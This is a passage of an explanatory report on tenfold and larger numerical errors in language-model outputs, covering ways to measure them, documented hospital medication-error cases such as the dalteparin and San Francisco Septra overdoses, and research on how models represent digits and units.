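# Order-of-magnitude errors in language-model outputs and how to catch them

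## Kinds of large numerical error and how to measure them

A magnitude error is an answer that is too large or too small by a factor of about ten or more. Examples include a dose of 1,200 milligrams when the right one is 120, and a reported profit of £10 when the company made £10 million. People have long made such errors, usually by misplacing a decimal point or mixing up two units. Large language models make them too, and people now use these models to suggest doses, check engineering calculations and summarise accounts.

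A language model writes by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text, and it handles the digits of a number like any other pieces. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the resulting mistakes, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, to the codes for those pieces, which don't represent magnitude on a continuous scale.

### Quantities, units and scales

A quantity is a number together with a unit. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking of physics equations*, call a statement such as "t = 30" physically empty until someone supplies the unit. NIST's *Guide to the SI, Chapter 7*, from the US standards institute, writes the value of a quantity A as a product:

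A = {A} × [A]

In the product {A}[A], {A} is the number and [A] is the unit. To express the same quantity, changing one requires changing the other. A gram is a thousand times smaller than a kilogram, so converting 0.152 kg to grams makes the number a thousand times larger, giving 152 g. Many magnitude errors come from changing only the number or only the unit.

A unit is an agreed amount, such as the metre or the gram, that people use to compare quantities of the same kind. A dimension is the kind of physical quantity, such as mass, length or time, whatever the unit. Milligrams and kilograms share the dimension of mass, while millilitres measure volume, which is length cubed. Two units of the same kind have a fixed conversion factor, which ISO's *Quantities and units* defines as the ratio of one to the other. For example, a kilometre is always 1,000 metres. Milligrams and millilitres have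 no such factor, so a nurse converting between them needs the concentration of the medicine, which differs from bottle to bottle.

Financial tables add a third part to the product, the scale factor, which is the multiplier that a table or tag applies to its figures, such as "in thousands". XBRL International, which maintains a widely used electronic format for company reports, gives the example of GBP 10 million. The tag on the figure has the property scale="6", for six powers of ten, and software converts the figure to 10000000. Each power of ten is one order of magnitude, so a thousandfold error is three orders of magnitude.

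### Where the errors enter

Some errors occur before the calculation starts, when the model copies the wrong value. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which sorts models' mistakes on medical calculations, gives the example of using yesterday's blood result instead of today's. The size of the error depends on which value the model copied. Yesterday's result is probably close to today's, but a birth weight in grams is a thousand times too large for a formula that needs kilograms.

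A decimal slip is a misplaced decimal point or an extra or missing zero. The other digits are correct, so the slip is easy to miss. The best current models still occasionally make this error. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on calculations in medical physics, the field that turns a radiation prescription into a delivered dose. The four best models gave 2,100 answers without outside software, and three of those answers contained a decimal slip that made a dose ten times too large or too small.

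Unit relabelling means changing a number's unit without converting the number. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five models simple word problems, then restated the lengths and volumes in smaller units and tested the models again. In one restated problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the model has to give the total length in metres. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. It got 98.0% of the problems right in their original units and 69.9% after the restatement, while the other four models stayed above 97%. Of Mistral Small 4's 301 wrong answers on the restated problems, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of ten, 70 by a hundred and 99 by a thousand.

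Relabelling a value with the wrong unit doesn't always produce an error that is a round factor. Wang and colleagues give the example of 134 micromoles per litre being used as 134 milligrams per decilitre. If the substance is creatinine, which doctors measure to check how well the kidneys work, the correct value is about 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, so the error is 88-fold.

Converting units in the wrong direction produces a larger error than forgetting to convert. If the conversion factor is k, forgetting to convert makes the answer wrong by a factor of k, while converting backwards makes it wrong by a factor of k². For centimetres and metres, those factors are 100 and 10,000. Human programmers make this mistake too. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) audits a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) for medical calculation and reports over 20 errors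 in the benchmark's calculators. One of them, a formula for insulin resistance, multiplied in a unit conversion where it should have divided.

Another kind of error is giving a rate on the wrong basis, such as per kilogram instead of per dose, or per day instead of per hour. Nusrat's list of 97 mistakes that a physicist could make includes reporting the machine setting for a whole course of radiation in place of the setting for one session. For a course of 25 sessions, that number is 25 times too high for any one session. Checking the arithmetic will not expose the error, because the number is correct for the whole course.

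In financial data, the typical large error is a lost scale factor. If "in millions" is omitted, GBP 10 million becomes GBP 10, and companies have made this type of error in real filings. Unclear headings make such errors more likely. NIST warns against labelling a graph "Temperature (10³ K)", because a reader who sees 3.2 on that axis may not know whether to multiply by a thousand, giving 3,200 kelvins, or divide, giving 0.0032, a millionfold difference. The word "billion" is also ambiguous, since in many countries it means 10¹² rather than 10⁹.

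Errors in different categories can produce the same wrong answer. Relabelling a milligram figure as grams gives the same amount as misplacing the decimal point by three places, and someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell which happened. Atta-Duncan notes that the power-of-ten pattern is consistent with a number being carried over under a new unit, but that the output does not show what happened inside the model.

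### One dose worked through

Suppose an 8 kg infant is due a dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) at 15 mg per kilogram, from a liquid that contains 24 mg per millilitre. These figures are for illustration and not for treatment.

8 kg × 15 mg/kg = 120 mg

120 mg ÷ 24 mg/mL = 5 mL

The right dose is 120 mg, or one 5 mL spoonful. A misplaced decimal point turns that into 1,200 mg, or 50 mL. If the scale shows pounds and someone enters the infant's weight of 17.6 lb as kilograms, the dose comes out as 264 mg, which is 2.2 times the right dose. If the software converts the weight but multiplies by 2.2 instead of dividing, the weight becomes 38.7 kg and the dose 581 mg.

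Confusing milligrams with millilitres is worse than any of these. A parent who reads "120 mg" as "120 mL" measures out 24 spoonfuls, containing 2,880 mg. This is 24 times the intended dose because the liquid contains 24 mg per mL. With a liquid half as strong, the same mistake would give a twelvefold overdose.

Basis errors can make an answer too small or too large. For an 8 kg infant, reading "15 mg per kilogram" as "15 mg per dose" gives an eighth of the right amount. If the reference book lists a daily total of 60 mg/kg, meant to be split into four doses, and the model treats it as a single dose, the infant gets 480 mg at once instead of 120 mg.

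In this calculation every input multiplies or divides, so a tenfold error in the weight is a tenfold error in the dose. Other formulas shrink or enlarge the error. One mistake on Nusrat's list is designing the wall of a treatment room with a weekly radiation limit given in millisieverts as if it were in sieverts, which makes the limit a thousand times too high. Designers measure such walls in tenth-value layers, each of which cuts the radiation to a tenth, so a wall that needs five layers would be built with two. The thickness would be wrong by a factor of only 2.5, which might not look odd on a drawing, but the radiation behind the wall would be a thousand times the limit.

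The opposite happens when someone multiplies an absorption rate per centimetre by a thickness in millimetres without converting the units. This makes the exponent ten times too large. For a sheet that lets through 37% of the radiation, the calculation gives about 0.005%, which is roughly 8,000 times too small. The size of the error therefore depends on whether a check uses the input, the result, or the quantity that finally causes harm.

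### Measuring the size of an error

The natural measure for errors of this kind is the log error:

log error = log₁₀(answer ÷ true value)

A correct answer scores 0, an answer ten times too high scores +1, and one ten times too low scores −1. Each further factor of ten adds or subtracts another 1. The table shows this score alongside the percentage error for the infant's dose.

| What went wrong | Dose given | Answer ÷ true value | Percentage error | Log error |
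|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 mg | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Decimal slip upwards | 1,200 mg | 10 | +900% | +1.00 |
| Decimal slip downwards | 12 mg | 0.1 | −90% | −1.00 |
| Pounds entered as kilograms | 264 mg | 2.2 | +120% | +0.34 |
| Pounds converted in the wrong direction | 581 mg | 4.84 | +384% | +0.68 |
| "Per kilogram" taken as "per dose" | 15 mg | 0.125 | −87.5% | −0.90 |
| Daily total given as one dose | 480 mg | 4 | +300% | +0.60 |
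| 120 mg read as 120 mL | 2,880 mg | 24 | +2,300% | +1.38 |

Percentage error penalises overestimates more than underestimates. An answer ten times too high is 900% off, while one ten times too low is only 90% off. A positive answer can never be more than 100% too low, so even an answer a thousand times too low is only 99.9% off. Averaging doesn't correct this imbalance. If one model gives a single answer ten times too high out of 100, another gives ten answers ten times too low out of 100, and all their other answers are exact, both have an average percentage error of 9%. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, showed that choosing between forecasting methods by average percentage error systematically favours those that predict too low, and that using the logarithm of the predicted value divided by the actual value removes this bias.

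Errors of the same size can cause different amounts of harm. A tenfold overdose of paracetamol can injure the liver, while a tenfold underdose leaves a child with a fever. It is therefore worth recording the sign of each error. It is also worth reporting the average size of the errors without their signs, because errors of +1 and −1 average to zero.

How large an error is acceptable depends on the task. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured log error on questions that call for a rough estimate. They counted an answer as correct to the order of magnitude if its log error was within 0.5 of zero, roughly a factor of three either way, and as catastrophic if it was off by more than 2, a factor of a hundred. By those limits the infant's 264 mg is correct and the 1,200 mg is not catastrophic, so the limits are useless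 for doses, though reasonable for rough estimates. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021) uses more lenient scoring that takes off a third of a point for each order of magnitude, so a tenfold error still earns two thirds of the marks.

The measure has some practical problems. One extreme answer can dominate an average. The worst answer that Fortuna and Bertalanič collected was wrong by 142 orders of magnitude, and they capped every error at 5 before averaging. The logarithm also fails when the true value is zero. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), where 209 of 608 true values were zero, avoids this by adding one to both the answer and the true value. This works for counts of people but not for doses, because the score then depends on the unit. The infant's tenfold overdose would score almost +1 in milligrams but only +0.29 in grams. Without the added one, it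 scores +1 in both units, a property that *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) calls unit invariance.

The reference value must also be correct. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* lists faults in the benchmark, including the factor for converting patches of fentanyl, a strong opioid, into an equivalent amount of morphine. The benchmark used 0.13, but the 2022 figure from the US Centers for Disease Control is 2.4. A model that used the official figure would have appeared to be wrong by a factor of 18.

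Most benchmarks do not report the size of errors. They set a pass mark, which for MedCalc-Bench is "within 5%". For the infant, an answer of 127.2 mg is 6% too high and fails. An answer of 120,000 mg is a thousand times too high, and it also counts as one wrong answer. A pass mark catches nearly any magnitude error if the answer key is right, but it does not distinguish a model whose failures are all near misses from one whose failures could kill. Wang and colleagues object that the same pass mark also accepts answers that are close to right but rest on faulty working. When they graded each step, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

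### Why magnitude errors need separate treatment

Magnitude errors are rare enough that ordinary testing can easily miss them. Nusrat's results included three decimal slips in 2,100 answers, or one in 700, and at that rate a test of 100 questions has an 87% chance of showing none. The overall rate also hides differences between tasks. All three slips occurred in calibrating a treatment beam, a task that accounted for only 210 of the answers, so its rate was one in 70. Three cases are too few to estimate either rate precisely, but the overall rate would badly mislead a department that wanted help with beam calibration.

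Large errors are also often harmful out of proportion to their number. An extra 6% in a dose of liquid paracetamol is only a third of a millilitre, but hospitals have documented many doses that were ten times too large or too small, known in medicine as tenfold errors. A wrong beam calibration on a radiotherapy machine affects every patient treated on it until someone measures the beam again.

Order-of-magnitude errors are easier to catch than other errors because people can sometimes see them without redoing the calculation. Hofmann and colleagues calculate that sunlight delivers about 1,400 watts to each square metre above the atmosphere, and compare this with a domestic toaster, which uses about 1,000. Anyone who knows the comparison would question a figure of 14,000 watts. Similarly, a nurse who usually gives infants a spoonful of this medicine would question a dose of 50 mL.

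Recognizing these errors requires knowing what the number is for. A dose of 1,200 mg is ten times too much for the infant, but the same rule gives exactly that dose for an 80 kg adult, and 264 mg is right for a 17.6 kg child. To see that either dose is wrong for the infant, a reader has to compare it with the infant's weight.

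## What hospitals have learned from tenfold medication errors

Children's hospitals have to check most prescribed doses against the patient's weight, because their patients range from newborns to teenagers of 100 kg or more. Hospitals have counted their tenfold errors, and investigators have reconstructed some of these errors hour by hour.

### How often tenfold errors happen and where they start

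*Tenfold medication errors* (Doherty and McDonnell, 2012) reviews five years of medication reports filed voluntarily by staff at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Of 6,643 reports, 252 described a tenfold error, or about one a week. The reported rate was 0.062 per 100 patient days, or roughly one error for every 1,600 days that a child spent in the hospital. The tenfold errors most often involved morphine.

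The errors arose at every stage, from writing the order to monitoring the patient. More than a third occurred while staff were giving the medicine, too late for a pharmacist or the ordering software to stop them. A column on the study, Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012), lists miscalculated doses and wrongly programmed pumps as the two leading sources. On many pumps the zero, the decimal point and the "enter" key sit close together, so a finger can easily hit two. Paper orders contributed to many errors, and almost as many got past computer ordering.

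Staff, patients and relatives caught 123 of the 252 errors before the medicine reached the patient. According to another column, Patient Safety Solutions' *More 10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2021), pharmacists and nurses made most of these catches. Of the 129 errors that reached the patient, 22 (about one in six) harmed a child.

The 49% catch rate is probably too high. U.S. Pharmacist's *When Poor Math Skills, Inattention Can Do Real Harm* quotes the study's finding that pharmacists were the most frequent reporters and interceptors of tenfold errors. A voluntary database contains only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. If a child received a tenth of a dose and nobody realised, that case is missing from both the total and the count of uncaught errors.

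Almost 30% of the Toronto errors were underdoses, particularly of drugs against infection. In a Welsh study summarised by Patient Safety Solutions, Tse and Tuthill found 50 errors of tenfold or more in children over three years, of which only seven (14%) were underdoses. The share may be low because underdoses are harder to notice. An underdosed child stays ill, which the original illness already explains, whereas an overdose produces new symptoms.

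The Welsh count averages about 17 errors a year for the whole country, compared with 50 a year at one hospital in Toronto. Toronto's patients were probably sicker and on more drugs, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Tse and Tuthill call their rate of one error per 3,797 admissions a minimum. Five of the Welsh children suffered temporary harm and all recovered.

Smaller studies give more detail on how these errors happen. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, a study of pump limits in newborn intensive care, examined 21 error reports and identified a mechanism in 11. Six of the 11 were decimal errors, three in the order and three in programming the pump. Five of the six made the infusion ten times too fast, and one made it ten times too slow. ISMP Canada (2009), part of a medication-safety institute, described six tenfold overdoses in children and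 two cases in which staff read an order for 1.5 mg of morphine as 7.5 mg. A check only for exact powers of ten would miss the two morphine errors.

Small patients are at particular risk because their doses are small in volume. Tenfold overdoses are more likely when the whole amount fits into one syringe, according to the EMSC Innovation and Improvement Center's *Key Points on Medication Errors*. A nurse who draws up 1 mL instead of 0.1 mL sees nothing unusual about the amount in the syringe.

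Even when a tenfold overdose for a larger patient is conspicuously bulky, staff may not catch it. PSNet, a US patient-safety site, describes a nurse who misread a correct order for 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The right dose needed four vials. The nurse took 32 from three dispensing machines and used two infusion bags to hold the drug. The patient died minutes after the infusion.

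### The dalteparin case

In March 2020 a four-year-old girl in an English hospital developed a blood clot in her leg. She had recently had a stroke with bleeding in the brain, so she needed a blood thinner but could easily bleed again. HSIB's *Weight-based medication errors in children*, by England's health safety investigator, follows what happened next. Her specialists agreed by email on dalteparin at 100 units per kilogram, twice a day. She weighed 15.2 kg:

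15.2 kg × 100 units/kg = 1,520 units, rounded down to 1,500 units

The prescribing doctor did this sum correctly, then opened the electronic prescribing system, which the hospital had used on adult wards for years and had introduced on this ward ten months earlier. A search for dalteparin brought up a list for adults. The doctor chose a pre-filled syringe of 15,000 units, and the software copied the syringe's full contents into the dose box. The doctor meant to change 15000 to 1500 but never did. The doctor typed "as per discussion with haematology" in the comment box, but the dose on the screen did not match the plan they had discussed.

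The software could have caught this error. It had a dose calculator, but nobody had entered the patient's weight, which the calculator needed. The hospital could also have set an alert for excessive doses, but it appears not to have set one for dalteparin. The order then went through several people in turn.

| Who checked | What they could see | Why the dose went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, Friday | The order, the comment and the national dosing guide | She thought the dose high, but took in the "15" and missed the extra zero. She was short of time and skipped her usual calculation. |
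| Pharmacy technician, Friday | A white worksheet that did not identify the patient as a child | The technician dispensed what the order specified. Before the new system, children's worksheets were pink. |
| Two nurses, Friday evening | The order, the comment and a syringe labelled with the girl's name | One questioned the dose. The other understood that the pharmacy had approved it. |
| Consultant, Saturday | The planned dose per kilogram | The consultant discussed the plan but did not open the prescribing system. |
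| Two nurses, Saturday night | The order, the comment and the dosing guide | One called it a "whacking" dose and looked it up, but knew that very ill children sometimes received doses outside the guide. |
| Registrar, Sunday | The planned dose per kilogram | The registrar relied on junior doctors to use the prescribing system. |
| Two nurses, Sunday evening | The order, the comment and the dosing guide | They found the dose out of range, then saw that doctors, pharmacy and haematology had apparently approved it. |

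At four of the five doses, a nurse either remarked on the size of the dose or looked it up. Each time, the comment about haematology settled the doubt, and every dose given without apparent harm made the next one easier to accept. The pharmacist had wondered how the nurses would prepare such a large dose, but she was also falsely reassured when she found that the manufacturer sold a syringe containing exactly that amount.

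HSIB counted seven successive checks and concluded that they were not independent, because they all drew on the same prescribing system. HSIB's human-factors adviser also distinguishes checking, which compares the syringe with the order, from verifying, which compares the order with what the patient should have. Hospitals tend to use one name for both. This syringe matched the order, so a perfect check would have found nothing wrong. The consultants had the right dose per kilogram in their emails and the nurses had the wrong total on their screens, but for three days nobody multiplied the dose by the patient's weight and compared the result with the total.

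The nurse caught the error by accident. On Sunday night, while fetching dalteparin for another child, she noticed a box with a purple band instead of the ward's usual orange. Some hours later the girl vomited blood. The nurse knew the normal dose from memory, worked out the girl's correct dose, and had the next injection stopped. The box and the blood had made her suspicious before she read the comment that had reassured everyone else.

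By then the girl had received 75,000 units instead of 7,500. A scan showed a new bleed in her brain. Her family told the investigators that she had been unable to walk or speak since that hospital stay.

### The San Francisco overdose

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy entered a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital for a routine bowel examination. He regularly took Septra, an antibiotic, and UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) confirms that the correct dose was one tablet. He received 38½ tablets, which most accounts round to 39.

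The tablet contained 160 mg. According to Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, a pharmacist had asked the doctor to correct the dose in an earlier order to 160 mg. The doctor typed 160, and the software added the unit, recording the dose as 160 mg per kilogram. Salber attributes this to a setting that reused the previous order's unit, while EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, describes a default to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kg.

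This was a basis error, so its size depended on the patient. Reading "160 mg" as "160 mg/kg" multiplies the dose by the patient's weight in kilograms, and 38½ tablets implies a boy of about 38.5 kg:

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38.5 tablets

The mistake produced a log error of +1.59 in this boy, but in a 10 kg toddler it would have been an exactly tenfold error.

The software did produce an overdose warning, but the doctor assumed it was another pointless alert and dismissed it. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue*, a primer on the problem. Robert Wachter, the UCSF physician who wrote a book about the case, explained in a talk that the system's warnings also looked much the same whether the danger was grave or trivial. The screen showed 160, the number the pharmacist had asked for. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital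 medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports Wachter's view that the staff saw the number they expected and missed the unit beside it.

The order then went to a dispensing robot, which packed the number of tablets specified. The robot had no rule about how many tablets a person could reasonably take. EyeWorld reports Wachter's suggestion that a person counting out the tablets might have stopped to question the order.

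The nurse was the first person to see all the tablets together. She was covering an unfamiliar ward and had previously given this drug only as a liquid or into a vein. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought the dose seemed like a lot and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode, which confirmed 39 tablets because the scan compares the packet with the order. She wondered whether the boy was in a research study, and gave him the tablets.

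The boy didn't object either, because his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. He later complained of anxiety, confusion and tingling, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), and those symptoms exposed the error. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

Once the doctor had dismissed the warning, every automatic step worked as designed. The robot and the scanner both carried out checks in HSIB's narrow sense, but the scan made matters worse because the nurse thought it confirmed something it had not tested.

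### Rules for writing numbers, and doses nobody has to calculate

Long before these cases, medication-safety bodies had written rules for writing doses so that a smudge or a hasty glance is less likely to cause a misreading. The table lists the best-known rules and two further recommendations from Patient Safety Solutions on spacing and unnecessary decimals.

| Rule | Risky form | Safer form | Possible misreading | Error factor |
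|---|---|---|---|---|
| No zero after a decimal point | 5.0 mg | 5 mg | 50 mg | 10 |
| Always a zero before a decimal point | .5 mg | 0.5 mg | 5 mg | 10 |
| Write "units" in full | 10U | 10 units | 100 | 10 |
| Avoid the symbol for micrograms | 50 µg | 50 micrograms | 50 mg | 1,000 |
| Leave a space after the drug's name | propranolol10mg | propranolol 10 mg | 110 mg | 11 |
| Drop decimals that don't matter | 72.2 mg | 72 mg | 722 mg | 10 |

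The dalteparin case includes an example of the third. HSIB could not tell from the handwriting alone whether the registrar's note from the Sunday round read "100U/kg" or "1000/kg".

The evidence for these rules is fairly thin. Doherty and McDonnell found that badly written decimal points and confusion over zeros were frequent contributing causes, so the rules target a real problem. But Patient Safety Solutions argues for them from individual misreadings, without comparing error rates before and after a hospital adopted them. The rules are worth following because they take almost no effort, but they are not a proven defence.

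They also leave many errors uncovered. The dalteparin order showed 15,000 units and the Septra order showed 160 mg/kg, both clearly legible and without a stray zero or doubtful abbreviation. Software can introduce errors too. After a system upgrade at several Australian hospitals, the software began repeating the last digit of doses, so that 17 mg became 177 mg.

A missing unit may be worse than an ambiguous one, because the next person has to guess. *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), from the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a woman whose home medication list gave her dose of digoxin, a heart drug, as 0.0625 with no unit. By the time she reached a rehabilitation facility, the dose had become ten times too large. The computer there did not accept milligrams, so the admitting doctor converted the wrong figure to micrograms and ordered 625 instead of 62.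 The conversion itself was correct, so reviewing it alone would not have caught the error. A pharmacist overrode the warning, and the patient died.

A more thorough remedy is to spare staff the calculation. Doherty and McDonnell recommended order forms with fixed doses for high-risk drugs, and software that calculates the dose from the patient's weight. In a simulation trial, Larose and colleagues (2017) found that precalculated doses reduced tenfold errors but not errors overall. This is roughly what one would expect, because looking up a finished dose removes the multiplication in which people misplace decimal points, but doesn't stop someone from choosing the wrong drug or reading the wrong line. The software also depends on the correct weight, and if someone enters it in pounds instead of kilograms, every dose calculated from it will be wrong.

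Tenfold errors are still a concern for hospitals. A lawsuit over a death in Florida in 2024 alleges a tenfold overdose of potassium phosphate, which doctors use to treat low levels of those minerals.

### What carries over to models

Several of these failures can be turned into tests. The simplest is to write the same dose as .5 mg, 0.5 mg and 500 micrograms and see whether the model's answer changes. Another is to give the model the digoxin entry, "0.0625" with no unit, and see whether it asks for the unit or assumes one without saying so. A third, based on the San Francisco error, is to separate the number from its unit by putting 160 in the text and "mg/kg" in a column heading or form field.

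The dalteparin case suggests a way to test a model for deference. A tester can show it the girl's weight and an order for 15,000 units, with and without the comment about haematology. If the model objects only when the comment is missing, it has the same weakness as the ward's checks. The test set should include doses that are ten times too low, which people seem to overlook, and some unusual doses that are correct. Staff accepted the overdose partly because correct doses on that ward were sometimes outside the guide, and a model that objected to every such dose would soon be as easy to ignore as the alerts in San Francisco.

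Other lessons apply less well to language models. A model does not hit two keys with one finger, and it does not end a 12-hour shift "shattered", as the nurses who gave the first dalteparin injection did. Its decimal errors must have other causes, so a remedy that works for tired people may not work for a model. A text-only model also lacks physical warning signs such as a pile of tablets or a purple box. The person who acts on its answer may have them, but such signs did not stop the nurses in San Francisco or in the phenytoin case.

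The error rates can't be compared either. The Toronto figure is one tenfold error per 1,600 patient days, and Nusrat's is one decimal slip in 700 model answers. A patient day can involve many doses, while an answer is a single calculation. The Toronto figure also includes only the errors that staff reported, whereas Nusrat graded every answer. A fair comparison would give clinicians and models the same calculations and mark all of them.

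## Why language models slip by powers of ten

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Models in the Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families use one token per digit, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 have single tokens for numbers of several digits, according to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026). Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, describe how GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a run of digits into threes from the left and puts any remaining one or two digits in a last token. By that rule, the right dose in the dalteparin case, 1500, becomes "150" and "0", and the wrong dose, 15000, becomes "150" and "00", so the tenfold error would change only the last token.

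The model writes numbers in the same pieces, from left to right. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. After "15", the number of digits that follow determines whether the result is 15, 1,500 or 15,000. The unit is another token with its own probability. If the question asks for metres, "metres" is a likely next word after almost any number. A model can learn during training to convert units, or write out the conversion as it goes, but nothing in the procedure forces the number and the unit to agree.

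### Digits and sizes inside the model

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) provided early evidence that models store numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most of the wrong answers differed from the right one by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When comparing two numbers, the model made mistakes about as often when they differed only in the hundreds digit (8%) as when they differed only in the last digit (6%), although numbers that differ in the hundreds digit are much further apart.

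Levy and Geva then trained probes, which are simple formulas for reading a number from the model's internal activity. Probes that read one digit at a time recovered every digit for about 91% of numbers, while a probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. The model represents each digit as a position on a circle, like an hour on a ten-hour clock. When the researchers turned one digit halfway round its circle, which should change it by 5, the model's answer changed to exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. The circles therefore affect the answer, but other things probably do too.

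An answer can be off by a multiple of ten without being off by a factor of ten. Answering 633 instead of 833 is an error of 200, but the answer is only 24% too low, a log error of −0.12. Changing one digit can multiply a number by at most nine, as when 100 becomes 900. A tenfold error normally needs a shift, meaning an extra or missing digit or a misplaced decimal point. The digit-by-digit account explains wrong digits well but leaves shifts mostly unexplained.

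Later studies have confirmed parts of this picture and disputed others. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that different model families store numbers in nearly the same wave-like patterns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that probes can read a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10) almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. Digit information is therefore present in large models as well as small ones.

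Researchers disagree about whether models also store a number's overall size. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how far apart different numbers lie in the internal activity of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The numbers' logarithms explained 55–63% of the pattern, while their digit counts explained only 8–15%. This suggests that models also store a rough size, but it doesn't refute Levy and Geva, who studied which digits a number has rather than how many.

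Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, estimated a number's size from the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter model, with a typical error of 2.3% in artificial questions and 19% in scientific papers. Both errors are small enough to easily expose a tenfold mistake. Yet when they asked seven small models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, the models were right only 50–70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Simple classifiers reading the same models' internal activity were right more than 90% of the time, so the models' answers often didn't reflect size information that was present internally. Extra training on such comparisons raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, which suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from too little training on them.

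Plain arithmetic mistakes rarely change the size of a number much. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to the tiny model Qwen3.5-2B, which got 44% of them wrong. The wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. With that average, at most about nine of the roughly 7,400 wrong answers could have been ten times too high. Up to about ninety could have been ten times too low, because an answer ten times too low has an error of 90%, compared with 900% for one ten times too high.

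Language models can misalign long numbers when adding them, as if one number had been shifted left or right. Bie and colleagues asked models to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and write only the answer. Many errors came from a wrong carry, which usually changes a digit by one. Others came from misalignment. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006, which is 8.4 times too large. Wrong carries and misalignment together accounted for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's.

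The Gemini models typically shifted a number by one place, while Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o tended to shift it by three. Bie and colleagues link this to tokens, since an error of one three-digit token changes a number by a factor of a thousand. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no token partly filled. This is good circumstantial evidence, but the numbers tested were far longer than any dose.

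### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied how models combine a number with its unit. They asked seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models answered without first writing out any working. The questions covered lengths and masses in metric units, imperial units and mixtures of the two.

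The researchers measured the gap between two quantities by the logarithm of their ratio, which is the sum of a part for the numbers and a part for the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m:

log₁₀(110 ÷ 1.2) + log₁₀(1 cm ÷ 1 m) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

A length of 1.2 m is about 9% longer than 110 cm, even though 110 is a much larger number than 1.2, because a metre is 100 times as long as a centimetre. In 5,000 such comparisons, the models were usually right when the quantities were far apart, but their accuracy fell sharply as the gap approached zero. Errors clustered where the quantity with the larger number had the smaller unit and the two differences nearly cancelled out. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system.

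If a model compared two lengths by first converting both to metres, its preference should depend only on the true gap between them. To test this, Sasaki and colleagues fitted formulas to predict how strongly the model Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer to the other. For quantities within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true gap explained 2% of the variation in that preference. A formula using only which number was bigger and which unit was bigger explained 76%.

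The researchers also changed the model's internal activity directly. While the model processed one question, they replaced the part that tracked the difference between the numbers with the same part from a second question, and the part that tracked the units with the same part from a third. The model's answer then tended to follow the new combination. It followed less reliably when they swapped other candidates, such as each length's size on a common scale. These results suggest that the model uses separate rules of thumb, roughly "the bigger number wins" and "the bigger unit wins", and adds up their effects. The researchers call this account simplified because several different mechanisms could produce the same results.

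The study is relevant because if a model handles number and unit separately, it can change one without changing the other. The study does not show that models overlook tenfold differences. Accuracy dropped most clearly for gaps within 0.2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where a factor of ten is a gap of 1. Written working seems to help, since a version of the 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering often converted the units explicitly and correctly.

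### The same quantity in different units

Atta-Duncan tested whether language models keep numbers and units together throughout a calculation. A program generated 3,600 word problems with exact answers, then restated some of them without changing the quantities. It turned some decimals into fractions and others into percentages, wrote digits as words, put large numbers into scientific notation, and converted lengths and volumes to smaller units. The 1,000 restatements of each kind brought the total to 8,600 prompts. Atta-Duncan ran them on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two of the five were the same Qwen model at different levels of compression.

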